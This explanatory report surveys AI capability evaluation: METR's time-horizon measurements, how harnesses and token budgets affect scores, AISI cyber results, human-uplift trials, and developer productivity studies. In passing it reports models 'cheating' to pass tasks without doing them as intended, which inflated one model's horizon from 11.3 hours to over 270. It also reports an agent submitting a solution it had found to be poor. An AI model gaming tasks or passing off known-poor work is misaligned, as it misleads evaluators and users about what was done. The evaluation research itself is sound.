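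METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January because the best models had solved nearly all the old ones. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty was already large below that level. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

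When a model can complete most of the longest tasks in a suite, its measured time horizon depends on how evaluators score a handful of runs. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, in which a model passes a task without doing it as intended. According to a July 2026 report by the technology news site eWeek, the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The same choice had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The effect was probably larger for GPT-5.6 Sol because it failed few of the longest tasks. If an evaluator counts some of those failures as successes, too few remain to lower the fitted curve much, and it crosses 50% far beyond any task in the suite.

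Most of the new suite's human completion times are estimates, as Faisal notes, and few of its tasks require judgment. In one that does, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour figure therefore applies to work that a program can grade.

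The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the calculation while treating the time humans need for each task as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

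### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most of its measurements in two harnesses of its own, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. For each action, Triframe makes one model call to suggest a strategy, several in parallel to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals, then executes the top-rated one. Outsiders have suspected that METR's harnesses hold the models back. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex, and have optimised them for their own models.

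In February 2026, METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and of GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary tests had suggested that, of METR's two harnesses, ReAct worked better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR modified Claude Code and Codex slightly, adding messages that showed the agent its remaining token budget and making the harness retry requests that timed out. It also read the records of tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses, and rescored those where the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

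METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. To make one sample from 200 tasks, an analyst draws 200 tasks at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The analyst recalculates both horizons from this sample, notes which harness did better, and repeats this many times. If one harness is ahead in nearly every sample, its lead probably does not depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

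Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, so the two were nearly even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. This favours Triframe, but one side would usually need to win at least 95% of the samples for the difference to be statistically significant. METR concluded that the vendors' harnesses do not make a huge difference to the time horizon. There could still be a moderate difference in either direction, because the intervals around individual horizons are wide. METR also notes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model specialised for programming, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

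Claude Code and Codex may have needed more tokens than METR's harnesses. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 16 million, regardless of harness. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off within that budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed, which makes a shortage of tokens an unlikely reason that Claude Code did no better than ReAct.

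The failures suggest a different explanation. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report to a user who was not there and offered to save its changes to the project's version history. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in a script that did not print the results.

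METR notes that people mostly use both products interactively and often check the agent's work. A user would have answered the offer, rejected the poor solution, or stopped the script when no output appeared. Without a user, nothing in the harness prompts a second attempt. METR thinks extra instructions not to give up early would help moderately, but it did not test them, and forgetting to print a result might be a simple mistake that would occur in any harness.

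An earlier comparison showed a much larger gap. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at less than one hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in its own default harness. The runs did not use exactly the same tasks, and METR called the finding preliminary. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for slightly different workflows than METR's tasks require.

### Tokens, hours and repeated attempts

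An evaluator can cap a run's tokens, hours or steps, and the choice favours some harnesses over others. Triframe generates and rates several proposals in parallel, so it uses many more tokens per action than ReAct but need not take much longer. A token limit therefore penalises it more than a time limit does. The number of actions a token budget allows can also depend on the model's interface. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran through an interface that could not return several outputs from one request, so METR's harness used more tokens per action, and METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens to compensate.

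How much a model can do within a time limit depends on how fast the provider serves it, which is unrelated to the model's ability. METR does not publish how long its agents take, because the times vary so much with the provider and the setup. A time limit may also stop a run whose work is already correct, as happened with Arjmandi's 20-minute limit.

Extra budget can go toward one longer run or several separate ones. A longer run lets the agent test its work and fix mistakes. Separate runs help when success depends partly on an early choice that the agent rarely revisits. They can also happen in parallel, so ten attempts take no longer than one.

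If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success in one attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.6% |

These figures overstate what repetition achieves on a real benchmark, because p differs from task to task and repetition helps only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate across all the tasks is 50%, and the formula with p = 0.5 predicts at least one success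 in six attempts on 98% of them. But six attempts would solve all of the first third, none of the second and nearly all of the last, for a total of about 66%.

Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program can check the answer but hard when the output is a research plan. One success in 25 attempts is of little use to a person who cannot tell which attempt succeeded.

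### Cyber scores by token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed results on budgets, mostly from its private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests run with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI's harness shortened old material so that the agent could keep working after its context filled up. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful run until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

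Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones did. An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluations become expensive when many tasks are each run many times.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on two simulated networks, where a model must complete up to 32 steps in sequence. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance rose with the logarithm of the budget and did not level off within the range tested.

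AISI later turned these results into time horizons in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), which uses the 80% horizon on narrow cyber tasks. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. On a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget under 30 million tokens.

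The estimates for smaller budgets may be somewhat too low. AISI used the same long runs to calculate the scores at every budget, counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within that number of tokens. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may explore widely at first, whereas one that expects 2.5 million might go straight for an answer. Separate runs under each limit would show whether this matters. This effect is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, particularly as some tasks had no successes below 10 million tokens.

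Budgets also affect how fast models appear to improve. Newer models make better use of long runs, so a small budget understates their ability more than it does that of older models. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, from Help Net Security, reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 4.7 months under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released in the year before its July study, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the February estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

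This seems to happen because longer tasks require more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task with the time the task takes a person, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The two rose together, with wide scatter. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a high time horizon depends on those tasks.

Outside cybersecurity, the gains from larger budgets vary. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by about 25% on two software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million increased them by about 22% on a test of mathematics and academic questions. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program, and help little when it gets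 weak feedback or none.

### When a plateau shows that the budget was large enough

If a score is still rising when the token budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do in that harness. Evaluators therefore look for a plateau, a range of budgets where the score stops improving. How much a plateau proves depends on how far the evaluator extended the budget and why the runs ended.

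When success rises with the logarithm of the token budget, a small extension is a weak test of whether a larger budget raises the score. If each doubling adds 4 percentage points, going from 40 million to 50 million tokens adds only 1.3 points. Random variation would easily hide a gain that small, and the curve would look flat on a linear scale. METR's rerun of Opus 4.5 is better evidence because it quadrupled the budget, which would have added 8 points at that rate.

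The plateau is more convincing if most runs ended because the agent submitted an answer. A jump in the score just before the limit is a warning sign. METR reminds its agents to submit when they have almost run out of tokens, and some then submit work they would otherwise have continued. Evaluators also have to check that the agent could use the extra tokens. If the harness lets the context fill up, or the agent repeats the same failed action for 20 million tokens, the curve will flatten even though the agent might have solved more tasks with a better harness.

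Scores can also plateau because of the tasks. On a suite of short tasks, the agent solves everything within its reach on a small budget, and broken tasks stay unsolved at any budget. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens on a suite with few very long tasks. This is compatible with AISI's gains at 50 million tokens, since the two organisations tested different models on different tasks. METR's result does not justify a 5-million-token limit for a newer model or a longer task. The latest models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving beyond 100 million tokens.

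Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a run with a small budget costs $2 and succeeds 4% of the time, which is $50 per success. A run with a medium budget costs $10 and succeeds 25% of the time, or $40 per success, and a run with a large budget costs $40 and succeeds 33% of the time, or about $121 per success. The medium budget has the lowest cost per success, but the score is still rising at that point. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs a larger budget, because the model may never succeed at some tasks with the medium one.

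## The same model tested alone and through a person

In chat, unlike in long unattended runs, the result also depends on the person using the model. Several research groups have measured this effect by giving the same questions to people alone, to people with a model, and to the model alone. On biology and mathematics questions, people usually did better with a model than without one, but worse than the model alone. In a large medical trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

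### Scores on the same questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested biology novices on questions relevant to biosecurity. All the work took place at a computer, so the results do not show whether a novice could carry out the procedures in a laboratory. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on long coding tasks, typically one each, either with or without AI. Everyone could search the web, and those with AI could also choose among several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

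The questions came from eight sets. In three of them, participants had to pick all the true statements from a list. In others, they had to choose a single answer, write a short answer or write a working program. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and 4 hours for questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. The limit was 5 hours for coding tasks, 6 hours for short-answer research problems and 13 hours for a multi-part virology exercise.

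Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the extra time may account for some of that lead.

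The models often scored higher alone than novices did using AI. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The models had a single prompt without worked examples, while the novices had an hour and a half, the web and several models to compare.

There were a few exceptions. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored about the same as the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. But that set had 18 questions, each answered by one person, so the novices got 5 right, about one more than the best model's average. Some participants had also found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

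AI access brought no detectable gain on the 13-hour virology exercise, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros, so the models' average on this exercise is a poor measure of their ability.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, led from Oxford and run from August to October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios about everyday health problems, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control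 group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, so uplift on that outcome was about zero. Uplift was negative for naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

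The 60-point gap on conditions may be partly due to the scoring rule. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, so a longer list had more chances to be right, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. On the course of action, where each answer was a single option, the models alone scored at least 12 points higher than the people using them.

*ChatBench* allows the same comparison on ordinary exam questions. Its main study had 650 paid participants in the United States and used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. The researchers assigned each participant either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for people who could use the chatbot right away. The two "person alone" columns differ because they come from different groups of people.

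| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | Person with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | Person alone (Llama group) | Person with Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

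GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone and 9 points when people used them. A buyer who looked only at the models' solo scores would overestimate how much more GPT-4o helps people than Llama does.

The scores for the models alone depend on the prompt. For the scores in the table, the researchers let the models answer freely. When they made GPT-4o reply with a single letter, as some leaderboards do, it scored 49% on high school mathematics instead of 85%. People using GPT-4o scored 70%, which is 21 points above its single-letter score and 15 points below its free-answer score.

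### Facts the model never receives

A correct answer can be lost at several stages between the question and the person's final choice, starting with the description of the problem. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when they received the full scenario. The models and scenarios were the same, so the average loss of about 26 percentage points arose in the conversation.

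The researchers then read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the opening message left out facts that the model needed, and only 7 of those users supplied more later. The scenarios deliberately contained irrelevant details, and people without medical training may not know which symptoms matter, but a doctor would ask about them. Some users also narrowed the conversation, for example by asking only whether stress could be the cause.

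The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The 26 points therefore reflect both this inconsistency and the facts that users left out. Separating the two would require rerunning the same conversations with the missing facts added.

Users in *ChatBench* often left out information too, but the interface stopped them from copying and pasting the question. The researchers wanted to imitate people who have a question in mind but no text to paste. The results probably exaggerate the loss for someone who has the problem in writing, such as a programmer with an error message.

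### Answers given too early

A model can also go wrong when the user supplies all the facts but spreads them over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by using a second model as the user. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and the simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

In one of the problems, Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and may not mention the melting until the end. A model that responds before then may give 3 hours as the answer (60 ÷ 20). The correct answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. To recover, the model has to discard its earlier answer.

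The study covered 15 models released up to spring 2025 and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90% would fall to about 55%. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop.

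Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared the best and worst runs. The score near the top of the range fell by only 16%, but the gap between the top and bottom more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but a user could not rely on getting a good run. Reasoning models did no better, and their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about facts the user had not yet given.

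On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instruction and 59.1% when it received the instruction in pieces. Restating all the facts in a final message raised the second score to 76.6%. When GPT-4o received the same list of facts in a new conversation, it scored 90.9%. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would therefore do better to start a new one with all the facts than to summarise them in the old one.

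*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1. GPT-4o, which was also tested, lost 19.3 points, compared with an average of about 28 across the six tasks in the 2025 study. The two versions of the test are therefore not equally severe, and only comparisons within the same study are fair. In the 2026 study, Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o.

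Li and colleagues also checked how much of the drop in score comes from the model's own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, a small part of the total loss. But on tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. Some of these changes would occur in any rerun, but the effect also varied by task. Removing the earlier replies helped with calls to software tools and hurt with programming, where an earlier draft may be useful.

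Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse in multi-turn conversation because they misread what the user wants, not because they have lost ability. Adding a mediating step between the user and the model reduced the loss. Such a step would belong to the harness, so the size of the loss may depend on the product as well as the model. Products that search documents for the model have a further source of error. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that splitting a question across messages changes what the search finds, even when the meaning stays the same.

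*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar decline using threads of real patient questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The cause is less clear here, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder. The test by Laban and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the task the same.

### Correct answers that people do not use

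The medical trial measures most directly how much is lost between the chatbot's replies and the user's answer, because the researchers recorded both. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, and users named one in less than 34.5% of their answers. So users named a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations where the chatbot had mentioned one.

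Users may have failed to recognise good advice rather than rejected it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users submitted, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. They may have relied on poor cues. In the transcripts, two participants explained their decision by how human or confident the AI seemed, which is a poor guide to whether its advice is right.

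The biology novices had the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify the participants' notes and found attempts to check the AI's output in 83% of cases. In 52%, participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

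Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some novices overruled correct answers from the models. This is only a correlation, and people may have deferred more on questions that the models were more likely to answer correctly. Even if deference did raise scores on these tests, it would be a poor general rule. It helps when the model is right more often than the person, and a novice usually cannot tell whether it is.

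### Help that people do not ask for

A person may also get less from a model because they don't know what it can do. None of these studies isolates this loss. A researcher could do so by training a random subset of participants to use the model and comparing their scores with everyone else's.

The indirect evidence comes mostly from the biology study. Participants used Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a detailed report, on only 37.5% of the tasks done with AI. But the researchers had limited them to one request an hour and advised them to use it sparingly, so ignorance does not fully explain the low figure. Only 12% rated finding errors as the most useful thing the models did. Yet correcting major errors was among the activities that increased most with AI access, and the researchers think it may explain more of the gain than explanations or information searches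 do. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 6 to 67 percentage points.

Novices also had to choose which model to use, without knowing which would score best on the test. The researchers could identify the best model only after grading them all. Some of the gap between the novices' scores and the best model's score therefore reflects a choice that nobody could have made reliably at the time.

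Refusals by the models could be another reason, since the questions touched on dangerous subjects. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. But the researchers measured this by whether participants' notes mentioned any difficulty, and someone who met a refusal may not have written it down.

### When people catch the model's errors

People can also improve on the model. In *ChatBench*, people using GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone on 15% of the questions and less accurate on 57%. With the weaker Llama model, which leaves more errors for a person to find, the figures were 44% and 39%.

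The researchers examined questions that a model had answered correctly in fewer than 10% of attempts on its own, but that people using it got right. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the user the correct answer, apparently because the user had phrased the question differently. In the rest, the user chose the right answer even though the model had not given it. Some of these will have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

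The clearest case is moral scenarios, where Llama scored 49% alone and 72% with a person. People without AI scored 79%, so most of the improvement probably came from the person's judgment, and Llama may have made the result worse. People with GPT-4o scored 79% on the same subject, higher than GPT-4o alone (72%) or people alone (73%). This would be synergy as Vaccaro and colleagues use the term, but neither difference is statistically significant.

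In the medical trial, too, some users steered the conversation away from a chatbot's mistake. One seems to have held back a symptom on purpose and later used it to test the conditions that the chatbot suggested. This works because the person has a fact that the model lacks, as in the rainfall example. On an exam question, the model can receive everything relevant in one prompt, which leaves the person less to contribute. Comparisons on fixed questions may therefore understate what people add in their own work.

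### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another model play the user. Bean and colleagues tested this approach by rerunning their trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

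A simulated user can be a worse predictor of people's accuracy with a model than the model's accuracy alone. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o's accuracy on each question when it worked alone had a correlation of 0.49 with the accuracy of people using it, while conversations with a simulated user gave a correlation of 0.41. Training the simulator on real conversations raised this to 0.63. For Llama, the trained simulator reached 0.65, only slightly above the 0.61 for the model alone.

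The problem extends to agents that use tools. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, using the same agent and 165 tasks. They compared the people with 31 simulators and found that the simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human users, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not consistently better at playing a customer.

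*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides some evidence in favour of simulation. It used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When the simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. Such simulators could be useful for comparing assistants. But a rank correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings put things in a similar order, and estimating uplift requires the actual level of performance. A simulator could rank every assistant correctly while making all of them look 20 points better than they are with people.

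The results on split instructions also depend on simulated users, and the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Laban and colleagues think the results underestimate the loss in real conversations, because their simulated user always supplies every fact eventually and never strays from the subject. But real users often put most of the facts in their first message, and the researchers acknowledge that revealing one fact at a time can seem adversarial. When they split instructions into only two pieces, the two models they tested still became much less reliable. The 39% drop is good evidence that models handle gradual instructions badly, but it does not estimate how much an ordinary chat user loses.

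## Randomised trials with programmers

People can add more when they have information the model lacks, and programmers who have maintained the same software for years know a great deal about it that they never put in a prompt. METR has run three randomised trials with programmers and researchers since early 2025. During that time the tools changed from assistants in a code editor to agents that work unattended, and it became much harder to compare work done with AI to work done without it.

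### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

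Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. If it was not, the developer could still use a search engine but no generative AI. The finished work went through the project's normal review, and the developer reported the total time, including any changes the reviewer asked for. The measure was

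S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a positive value means that AI made the work slower.

AI increased completion time by an estimated 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but the coin tosses had by chance assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using predictions the developers had made before the toss. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

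The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain and could have been as small as 2%. But it gives much stronger evidence against the predictions, since even a 2% slowdown is far from a 24% saving.

Because the researchers fixed the task list before randomisation, developers could not appear more productive by splitting one job into several or writing longer code. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work, so a study that counted lines would have found a large gain instead.

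### Why the developers were slower

Most of the AI-assisted work was synchronous pairing. The developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could choose not to use AI on any task, so a slowdown means they often used it when it slowed them down. A few said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted some of the delay knowingly.

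Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took only 4% of their time, so faster models alone would not have removed the slowdown. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In the medical and exam studies, a wrong answer from the model often became a wrong answer from the person. In this trial, the developers and the project's reviewers caught most faults, so poor output mainly slowed the work.

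Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of the AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers knew best. But the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as speculative.

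Lack of practice is another possible explanation for the slowdown. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post named after the paper, Willison argues that AI-assisted programming has a steep learning curve and that most of the participants were still learning. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. But developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed about as much as those who had not, and the researchers found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. One developer's result is too little evidence to tell whether hundreds of hours of practice would make a difference.

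Nate Rush, a coauthor of the trial, raised a harder problem in a reply that Willison quotes. Developers with a great deal of AI experience might become worse at programming without it. The measured benefit of AI would then grow even if AI-assisted work got no faster, because the unassisted work it is compared with would be slower. The measured benefit for a skilled programmer therefore depends on whether the baseline is someone who still works without AI every day or someone who has stopped.

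The result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that early-2025 tools slowed down one group of experts on software they knew well. The experts neither expected nor noticed the slowdown, and outside forecasters did not expect it either. The result does not show that the tools slowed down most programmers, and Becker and colleagues point out that it is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Models' time horizons have also grown many times over since early 2025.

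The trial also did not test autonomous runs. In preliminary work on several of the same projects, the researchers found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix without help, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works would count many of these attempts as successes, although a project reviewer would send them back. An agent from that period could therefore score well when run autonomously and still leave its user with much of the work.

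### The late-2025 trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. METR again randomised each task but included more developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

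METR (2026) estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and estimated a 6% speedup for all developers combined.

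METR called the data behind the change from 19% slower to 18% faster an unreliable signal, but *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a post on a personal blog, complains that people were soon citing the 18% as METR's new finding. The two figures do not describe exactly the same developers, since 6 of the original 16 did not take part again. The estimated saving was also smaller for the new developers than for the returning ones. This is unexpected because the new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where the first trial had suggested that AI would help more. The intervals are wide enough for this difference to be chance.

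METR still thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than developers did a year earlier. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants and regards the trial's data as very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### Missing people and missing tasks

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without it, and a growing share of developers, those who expected the most from AI, refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier, but it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

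Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the experiment. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six. The developer withholds the four and submits the six, so the trial reports a saving of 5%. The true average across all ten tasks is

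(4 × 60% + 6 × 5%) ÷ 10 = 27%

Randomisation cannot correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the six submitted tasks. The 5% figure is correct for those tasks, and a larger trial would only measure it more precisely.

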